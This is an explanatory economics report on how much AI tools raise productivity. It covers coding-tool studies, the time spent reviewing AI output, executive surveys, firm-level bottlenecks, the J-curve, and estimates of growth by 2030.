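Demirer and colleagues compared successive kinds of coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. Some tools complete lines of code as the developer types. Others are agents that edit code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work alone until they finish a task. Because the tools were not assigned at random, the researchers matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

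Researchers counted commits, the small packages of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent, and newer tools raised them further. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding independent agents brought it to 180 percent.

The increase was much smaller by the time the software was ready for users. With all three kinds of tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that others can install). Similarly, the number of new apps on four big app marketplaces rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

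According to the paper, more code is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. The paper's estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 (zero would mean not at all). At that value, if code and human effort matter equally at some stage and human effort stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only about 26 percent.

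Because the tools were not assigned at random, some of the estimated effect could come from developers adopting AI just as they became busier. The researchers found that adopters had not already been speeding up compared with their matches, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a further check. However, they could not measure code quality well and had little information on software that companies build for their own use. If each release now contains much more than it used to, a 30 percent increase in releases would understate the gain.

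### When checking cancels the saving

The time spent checking AI output helps explain why the same tool can save one person hours and slow another down. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, getting a draft takes 10 minutes and reviewing it takes 20. If the draft is good, the worker saves 30 minutes, but if it is bad, she still has to do the task by hand and spends 90 minutes in total.

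On average, the task takes 30 minutes plus 60 minutes times the failure rate. If 20 percent of drafts fail, the average is 42 minutes, a saving of 30 percent. If half fail, the average is 60 minutes, so redoing them cancels the whole saving, and at any higher failure rate she would be faster without AI.

The break-even point depends heavily on the review time. The table gives the average number of minutes for the same task.

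| Share of drafts that fail | 5 minutes of review | 20 minutes of review | 40 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 36 | 56 |
| 25% | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| 50% | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| 75% | 60 | 75 | 95 |

AI saves time if fewer than three quarters of its drafts fail when review takes five minutes, or fewer than one in six when review takes 40 minutes. In real work, AI can often save time at higher failure rates, since a worker can usually repair a bad draft instead of starting again. If every bad draft took 15 minutes to fix, AI with a 20-minute review would save time no matter how many drafts failed. That assumes the worker notices every error.

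OpenAI made a similar calculation with tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to write assignments based on their own work. These took an expert seven hours on average to complete. Other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The paper calculates how long an assignment would take if an expert tried the model first, reviewed the result, and did the work by hand if the result was not good enough.

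OpenAI's announcement said that models could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Once the calculation includes review and repeated work, GPT-5 makes experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Lijo points out that review limits the speedup however good the model is. Reading GPT-5's work takes more than a quarter as long as doing the job by hand, so even perfect drafts would make experts at most 3.6 times as fast. Nobody timed people working this way from start to finish, and the assignments came with complete instructions, which real ones often lack.

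A reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking for errors. Lijo considers an error that takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours of someone's time if the reviewer misses it. If the error is there, each extra minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

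A careful reviewer therefore stops checking at the same level of risk whatever the model. She checks for about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts contain an error and for less than a minute if 1 percent do, but in both cases about 0.85 percent of the finished documents contain an error. A better model saves her time but does not improve the final work until it is so reliable that she can stop checking.

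### Faster and worse, or faster and better

A worker can always save time by skipping the review, so carelessness can look like productivity in an experiment that measures only speed. In the 60-minute example, a worker who never checks finishes in ten minutes. If 20 percent of drafts contain an error that takes up four hours of a colleague's time, the colleague loses an average of 48 minutes per task. Subtracting that from the 50 minutes the worker saves leaves a net saving of two minutes.

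In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it worked 25 percent faster and produced better results. The researchers also chose a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond what the model could do well. The consultants with AI were again faster, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The data cannot show whether they trusted the model too much or had little reason to check its work because it was only an experiment.

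AI can also make work both faster and better. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast-cancer screening with or without support from an AI system that reads X-ray images (not a language model). According to Imas's summary, radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with AI and found 29 percent more cancers, without raising the rate of false alarms. Between screenings, 82 cancers came to light in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the lighter workload had not led radiologists to miss more cancers.

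### What the experiments leave out

Experiments usually test tasks that people already do, so they miss work that nobody would have attempted without AI. Imas describes a survey of Danish workers in which about 8 percent of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks. The figure was 17 percent at employers that actively encouraged AI use.

It is easy to overestimate the value of work that people would not have done without AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If she would have spent at most three hours on it, the chart is worth three hours of her time, and she has gained two hours rather than 19. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated the increase in the value of the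 work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even those figures may be too high. METR was able to look up the work of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Experiments also tend to miss costs that fall on other people. A trial that times only the person who wrote the code, for example, leaves out the time others spend reviewing and fixing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a panel of 22,000 developers in which individuals kept producing more with AI, but review times, faults per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than their output. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites evidence that code written with AI needs more rework and that experienced core developers do most of it.

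Using AI can reduce how much people learn from a task. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who let it do the work. People also need to be good at finding faults when they check an AI's code, so relying on AI while learning could make review slower or less reliable later.

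One company's gains from AI can come at the expense of other companies. The shopping platform sold more when it used AI, but the experiments could not show whether its customers bought less elsewhere. Fang and colleagues note that if competing shops adopt the same tools, stronger competition could cancel some of the gain.

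## Why time saved on tasks does not always become output at firms

A firm produces more with AI only if its employees use it for a good part of their work and do something valuable with the time they save. Many firms now use AI in some way, but few executives think it has raised their firm's output per worker.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Adoption is rising quickly: *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Census figures of 5 percent for February 2024 and 18 percent for December 2025.

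How much a person or firm uses AI, or adoption intensity, is separate from whether they use it at all. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". American workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly identical jobs therefore often differ in whether they use it.

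*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, to measure how intensively they use it. The measure is the number of output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model writes. The total grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that already had the product in June 2025 roughly quadrupled their use, so they accounted for about half the growth.

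Tokens are a rough measure of useful work, though. If a new model answers the same question at twice the length, the count doubles even if the employee gets no more done. Use also jumped in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that the jump came from a change in the product rather than from employees gradually finding more uses for it.

Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The companies that buy OpenAI's product are also larger than those that don't. Among US public companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI and others were its paid contractors, and their data cover only OpenAI's products.

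### What nearly 6,000 executives report

The best evidence on how AI has affected whole firms comes from Yotzov and colleagues. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions, mostly through central banks' regular business surveys.

| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years | Expected productivity gain over the next three years |
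|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

The US adoption figure is more than four times the Census Bureau's figure for the same period, probably because the two surveys measure adoption differently. In three of the four countries, including the United States, Yotzov and colleagues gave firms with more employees more weight, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Their list of technologies also included robots, autonomous vehicles and image processing. The most common use was generating text with language models, but only 41 percent of firms did this.

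More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not changed the number of people they employed. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, defined as sales per employee, by an average of 0.29 percent over three years. They themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28 percent didn't use it at all.

They expect much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. UK firms that expected cuts said about two thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving. Around 3,000 US employees who answered the same questions instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms, by 0.5 percent, and they expected it to raise productivity by 0.9 percent.

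A gain of 1.4 percent over three years would add a little under half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The 2.3 percent gain forecast for the US would add about three quarters of a point a year, which would be noticeable but far from transformative. That is half the difference between the slow productivity growth of the 2010s and the faster growth of the computer boom.

### How far to trust executives

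Executives who report that AI has had no effect may often be missing a small one. They know their sales and staff numbers, but not what these would have been without AI. If a firm's sales per employee usually move by several percent a year, nobody there could notice that AI had added half a percent.

The averages are also rough because the executives chose from five answers, such as "no impact" or a gain of more than 5 percent. About 12 percent of firms expect a gain of more than 5 percent, and Yotzov and colleagues counted each of these gains as 7.5 percent. If those gains averaged 15 percent, the overall forecast would be about 2.3 percent rather than 1.4.

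On the other hand, these executives had little reason to exaggerate. Nobody paid them to take part, and the survey teams in the United States and Britain had checked who they were. Their earlier forecasts about their own firms were also informative. In one set of about 36,000 forecasts, a firm that expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's saw them grow about five points faster on average. However, next year's sales are easier to predict than the effects of a new technology.

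Executives in another survey reported far larger gains. Morgan Stanley interviewed more than 1,700 senior executives in two rounds, in October 2025 and April 2026. Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* reports that their average estimates of the productivity gain from AI ranged from 8.2 to 12.3 percent across ten industry groups, supposedly within only 12 months. If those gains were typical of whole firms, it would be very strange for nine in ten executives in the central-bank surveys to have seen nothing. Morgan Stanley's executives may have had particular AI projects in mind. If a customer-service department becomes 10 percent more productive but employs only a tenth of the staff, the firm as a whole gains about 1 percent.

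When executives talk to investors about AI and productivity, they mostly talk about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Monsanto reports in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* that by late 2025, 15.6 percent of the sentences about productivity concerned AI, up from 1.5 percent three years earlier. About 95 percent of the AI sentences were about the future, compared with 74 percent of the other productivity sentences.

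Profits show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had not risen. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, notes that profit margins at the seven biggest US technology companies rose from about 15 to 25 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, while those of the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index stayed around 10 percent (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). Margins are a weak test of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, but they do not suggest a large hidden gain.

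### Time that workers keep

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) examines what happens to the time that AI saves. It uses a survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025, of whom 52 percent had used generative AI for work and 37 percent had done so in the previous week. These recent users said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20 percent.

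Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. Those who saved the most time did not report the largest increases, as would be expected if workers used the time they saved to produce more. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of work time that users spent on breaks and idleness was 1.3 percentage points higher. Those who saved more time were happier with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same.

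Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure, but judging by their figures, leisure seems to account for only part of it. Someone who is at work for 40 hours a week and actually works for 36 of them would save 82 minutes, which is 3.8 percent of the 36 hours. Her extra leisure would be 31 minutes, which is 1.3 percent of the 40 hours. The other 51 minutes must go elsewhere, perhaps into going home earlier or doing tasks that she does not count as extra output.

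The near-zero correlation is also not conclusive. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's experiment with programmers showed, and errors in their answers would hide a real relationship. More than a third of users said they produced less with AI, and 40 percent of them blamed their own inexperience with it, so some of the missing output may appear as people learn to use AI.

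Workers have reason to keep some of the time they save. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes a report in two hours instead of three has little reason to tell her manager, who might give her another report to write for the same pay. Managers often have no plan for the saved time. Rogelberg describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42 percent said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week. Most said they had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not using it for more strategic work.

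### Bottlenecks and review queues

Even if employees put all their saved time into more work, the steps that AI has not sped up limit what the firm can finish. The consulting firm Bain estimates that writing and testing code makes up about 25 to 35 percent of software development work. The rest includes working out what customers need, reviewing code and attending meetings.

Suppose writing and testing code takes 30 percent of a project's time, and AI makes that part twice as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 85, so the firm can complete about 18 percent more projects a year. Even if AI wrote and tested the code instantly, each project would still take 70 days, and the firm could complete only 43 percent more.

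Writing code faster can also slow down the steps that follow. Suppose a team writes 20 sets of code changes a week, and its senior engineers can review 25. With AI, the team doubles its output to 40, but the firm finishes only 25, a quarter more than before. The review queue grows by 15 a week. After four weeks, 60 changes are waiting, so a new one takes more than two weeks to reach a reviewer. By then, other engineers may have altered the code around it, and its author may have to redo it.

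He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that committed in 2025 to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer gets accepted. The obstacle was that AI wrote code faster than people could review it. A target like this also gives engineers a reason to split one large change into several small ones, which raises the count without adding anything to the product.

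Other software teams show the same strain. In June 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for managing engineering teams, used data from more than 10,000 developers to compare teams. Those that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. Companies as a whole did not improve on standard measures of software delivery.

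Queues don't have to get worse, however. In the three months to January 2026, engineers at more than 700 companies submitted more pull requests and got them through faster, according to Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*. Teams may have learned to review more efficiently, or they may have become less thorough. Jellyfish sells tools for tracking engineers' work, so it benefits from interest in such figures, but it concedes that the number of new features companies ship is the better test.

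Demirer and colleagues found that each kind of AI coding tool they compared increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

Time saved writing code can be lost later if the code is poor. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adopters sped up at first, but their code became more complex, and complex code is slower to change. A firm that measured only the first few months would overestimate its gain.

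### More output that few people want

Some of the extra work results in a finished product that still earns the firm very little. As Demirer and colleagues showed, more new apps are being released, but a growing share of them never reach even a modest audience. The apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The paper also cites research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books released on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

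Managers can encourage this kind of work by rewarding the use of AI rather than its results. Meta and other technology companies ranked employees by how much AI they used, and some employees used it just to climb the rankings, which raised costs. David Martin, who leads Boston Consulting Group's work on organisations, told Fortune that this practice had "probably run its course". Some of the rapid growth in token use may reflect this practice rather than growing output.

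### The productivity J-curve

All these losses could be temporary. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have reorganised around it by redesigning processes, training staff and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work as a cost, but they mostly don't count the improved organisation as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

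Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $100 of goods per hour worked. For 50 weeks, the firm moves 5 percent of those hours from production to redesigning its processes around AI. Everyone then returns to production, and the new processes make each hour 10 percent more productive.

| Stage | Hours of production a week | Hours of redesign a week | Measured weekly output | Measured output per hour |
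|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $100 |
| Redesign | 950 | 50 | $95,000 | $95 |
| Afterwards | 1,000 | 0 | $110,000 | $110 |

During the redesign, the firm appears 5 percent less productive, although its staff are as capable as before and are building something useful. If the redesign work is worth what the same hours would have produced, the firm's true output is still $100,000 a week, of which it invests $5,000 in the redesign.

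When the redesign ends, measured productivity jumps from $95 to $110, or by almost 16 percent. The true improvement is 10 percent, so the statistics first understate the firm's progress and then overstate it. The firm gives up $250,000 of output during the redesign and gains $10,000 a week afterwards, so it breaks even 25 weeks after the redesign ends. If it kept 5 percent of its staff on redesign permanently, measured productivity would stay below true productivity, but measured growth would be accurate again after the initial shift.

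Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computers. When they included the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, US total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures, though that gap had built up over decades.

Ricoh, a digital services company, used AI to automate the processing of insurance claims. Rogelberg summarises the case, which was written up by Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Ricoh paid consultants about $500,000 and then $200,000 a month in AI fees, and at first the process cost three times as much as doing the work by hand. The division eventually became three times as productive, but it reduced its staff only from 44 to 39. To use all of that gain, it would have needed well over twice as many claims.

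### What would count against the J-curve

Someone who believes in the J-curve can explain away any lack of results by saying it is too early to tell. A firm whose redesign will pay off next year looks the same today as a firm that is wasting its money, since both have higher costs and no extra output.

Reorganisation could hide a true productivity gain of 3 percent only if it took up an extra 3 percent of a firm's hours, or more than an hour a week for every full-time employee. Some firms have surely done this. But the US employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only about 1.8 hours a week, so it is hard to believe that most of the firms reporting no effect were reorganising on that scale. A simpler explanation is that most of them have barely begun to use AI.

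Comparing firms over time would be a better test. If the J-curve is right, a firm that redesigned its work in 2025 should produce more per hour by 2028 than a similar firm that did not. If firms that reorganised early and seriously have no such advantage, the J-curve will be wrong about the firms it should fit best.

Executives' forecasts can also be checked against later results, because the surveys in *Firm Data on AI* are due to be repeated twice a year. UK executives raised their forecast of the three-year gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent between early 2025 and the following winter. If executives in early 2029 still report almost no gain but again expect a large one within three years, it would be reasonable to stop believing their forecasts.

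### The claim that 95 percent of AI projects return nothing

Commentators often quote a finding that 95 percent of company AI projects had no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by researchers at Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced company AI projects.

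The 5 percent success figure covers AI tools built for a specific business task, not general chatbots. About 60 percent of the organisations had considered buying or building such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a marked and lasting benefit. The other 95 percent therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot, some of which never considered such a tool. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded.

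The researchers judged success mainly by what users and executives told them rather than by company accounts, so "no return" often meant nobody had noticed or measured one. They also looked for results about six months after a pilot, when a firm like the one in the J-curve example would still be in its dip. The sample was small, and people who answer surveys at conferences are not typical. General chatbots did better, with about 40 percent of organisations deploying them. Project NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and its report recommended similar tools.

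The claim is therefore poor evidence that AI projects fail, though it suggests that many firms found it hard to fit specialised tools into their work in early 2025. The similar-sounding finding that nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity comes from a much better sample. It also covers productivity across the whole firm, so it includes many firms whose AI projects were too small to affect the total.

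### Furman's three groups of firms

Gains can differ widely between firms even when the average is close to zero. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports the views of Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman thinks some firms have become less productive for now because they have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have no extra output yet. He thinks most firms have not started to use AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and become much more productive.

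Furman's figure is an informal estimate, but it fits the executives' answers fairly well. About 11 percent of them reported some effect on productivity, and most of these effects were positive. The survey gives less evidence of firms losing from their experiments. There may be few such firms, or their executives may count the extra staff as an investment rather than a loss of productivity.

Furman expects the struggling firms to learn to use AI well and the others to start using it. He is optimistic partly because firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so they could gain a lot even if the models stopped improving. How much this adds to annual growth depends on how quickly firms learn. If all firms were the same size and using AI well made each one 10 percent more productive, raising the share that do so from 10 to 30 percent would raise average productivity by about 2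 percent. That would add half a point a year to growth if it took four years, but only 0.2 points a year if it took ten.

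## How much growth AI could add by 2030

Economists estimate AI's effect on a country's economy from how much of its work AI will change and how much cheaper that work will become. Many use the same basic formula, but their estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year, mostly because they put different numbers into it.

### From cheaper tasks to national output

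The formula is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of output times the cost saving. If some tasks account for 5 percent of output and AI makes them 15 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent.

Out of every $100 of output, the country used to spend $5 on this work and now spends $4.25. The labour and equipment that cost the other 75 cents can make something else. That gain of 0.75 percent is a total, so if it takes ten years to arrive, it adds only about 0.075 percentage points a year to growth.

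The rule works best for small savings, and it assumes that the economy uses its resources efficiently. If workers spend the time AI saves on longer breaks, as some of the Korean workers seem to have done, output doesn't rise and the rule overestimates the gain. The rule also leaves out tasks that don't exist yet, since their share of output is zero.

GDP usually rises by more than TFP, because firms buy more equipment to take advantage of a useful technology. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible futures for the US economy, and in each, AI raises GDP about two and a half times as much as TFP.

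### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of the formula is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, assumed AI could do or help with about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that within ten years employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, so AI would affect 4.6 percent of all work. It would cut labour costs on that work by 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the work's total cost, so the total would fall by 15.4 percent.

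Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) quotes this figure, but a later version of Acemoglu's paper has 0.66 percent. In both estimates, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

Two of these inputs rested on thin evidence. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, which interprets images, and the 27 percent was an average from two early experiments on writing and customer support. Korinek and colleagues use newer figures for similar quantities, so readers can see how much each input matters.

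| Input | Acemoglu | Newer figures | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do or help with | 20% | 20–50% | 0.7–1.8% |
| Share of those for which firms use AI | 23% | 10% in mid-2026, 40% by 2030 in the middle scenario | 0.3–1.2% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 26–36% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 60% | 0.7% |

Later evidence has largely supported the estimated saving per task, but the total gain depends much more on how many tasks AI can handle and how often people use it for them. Taking the highest figure in every row gives a gain of 4.3 percent over ten years, or about 0.4 points a year. This is six times Acemoglu's estimate but still far from a boom.

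The formula also gives a rough figure for the gain so far. Based on where people use Claude at work, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of US tasks in mid-2026. They assume that people used it about 10 percent of the times those tasks came up, so AI had a part in only 1.4 percent of all work. With their estimates of the saving, this comes to a total TFP gain of about 0.3 percent. Jason Furman's informal guess is similar. According to 冯, he thinks AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019.

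### Economists who expect more

Acemoglu's low figure reflects his view of which tasks AI can learn. According to AI Frontiers, he separates easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success, while success at hard tasks depends on context and may take a long time to show. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, instead thinks that tasks range gradually from easy to hard and that AI will continue to learn harder ones.

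The evidence on AI progress partly supports both. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as we would expect from Acemoglu's distinction. But they can now finish week-long programming tasks, which many people would have called hard in 2024.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024, questioning several of his inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that their own estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, ten times his. Using Acemoglu's formula, they got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on how they read the evidence. They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it matched the effects of electricity or computers.

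A gain of 0.7 points a year adds up to about 7 percent over a decade. Even with the highest savings in the table, AI would need to be used in about a third of the economy's work to produce that gain. This is possible by 2034, but only if AI use grows more than twentyfold from its mid-2026 level.

Large institutions also disagree about how fast people will adopt AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth, while the bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points. AI Frontiers attributes the gap to different views about the obstacles to adoption. For example, a hospital that wants AI to read its scans may need approval from regulators, payment from insurers and a clear answer about who is liable for a missed tumour. Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever makes money,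 and firms and rules to adapt.

### Weak links

Hulten's rule can mislead when savings are large, because a task that becomes very cheap no longer makes up much of total costs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth may well speed up eventually, but that "weak links", the essential production tasks that AI has not improved, will delay most of the gain. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

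In the simplest case, every product needs the same fixed mix of tasks. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 products a day, and 20 of them do a task that AI then takes over at no cost. If those 20 can move to the other tasks, each product needs only 0.8 of a worker's day, so the firm can make 125 a day. It cannot make more than that, however good AI becomes at that one task.

In general, if AI makes a share s of the work free, it multiplies output by 1/(1−s).

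| Share of work that becomes free | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

The 2 percent case is roughly what would happen if all software became free, since software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy.

Under this rule, making AI better at tasks it already does soon adds little. Halving the cost of a fifth of the work raises output by 11 percent, and cutting it by 90 percent raises output by 22 percent. Making that work free adds only three more points. Extending AI to new tasks raises output far more, especially when few tasks are left. Going from 80 to 90 percent of the work doubles output, which is why Jones expects the large gains only after AI and robots have taken over most of the weak links.

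Computers have followed this pattern. Jones said in a talk (San Francisco Fed, *Chad Jones*, 2025) that the share of GDP paid to computers fell from about 3 to 2 percent over the past 25 years. People bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster than the quantity rose. By Hulten's rule, an improvement of the same size in computers therefore added less to GDP as that share fell.

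The 25 percent gain also requires the 20 displaced workers to move to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, the firm still makes 100 products. This helps explain why some of Jones's figures are lower than those in the table. Conversable Economist describes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent instead of 100 percent. The formula gives 19 percent if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.2) and displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks.

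### How fast the gains could come

Growth could be fast for a few years even though the total gain is limited. If AI cut the cost of a fifth of all work to zero within five years, the resulting 25 percent gain in output would add more than 4 percentage points a year to growth. Spread over 25 years, the same gain would add less than 1 point a year.

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how quickly AI could raise growth. They find that automation's main benefit is to move tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, machines' productivity has grown about 5 percent a year faster than people's, and firms have automated about 2 percent of tasks a year. In their simulation based on these rates, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but very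 slowly at first. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

They call these results very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past. A more basic problem is that AI may spread faster than earlier machines did. A tractor helps only with farm work, but a company can add a new skill to a chatbot and offer it to hundreds of millions of people the same day.

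The ceiling is also less firm than the simple case suggests, because firms can redesign products to need less of a scarce task and customers can buy other things. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, making a fifth of the work free would raise output by 56 percent if workers could move freely. Estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one, and above one there would be no ceiling.

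Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that inventors can target the bottlenecks, and that Jones and Tonetti leave out AI's ability to improve itself. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that the limit will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case.

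These objections are good ones against a forecast for 2060 but weaker against one for 2030. In four years, people will probably still be doing most of the physical work, and AI will have had little time to design, test and build machines that could replace them. The weak-links argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth this decade, but a poor reason to doubt an extra percentage point or two of growth a year, which is far below the ceiling.

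### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues run to the start of 2030 and have no probabilities attached. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI and benefits if investors and customers expect AI to transform the economy. According to the paper, its views are not necessarily the company's.

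| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
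| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

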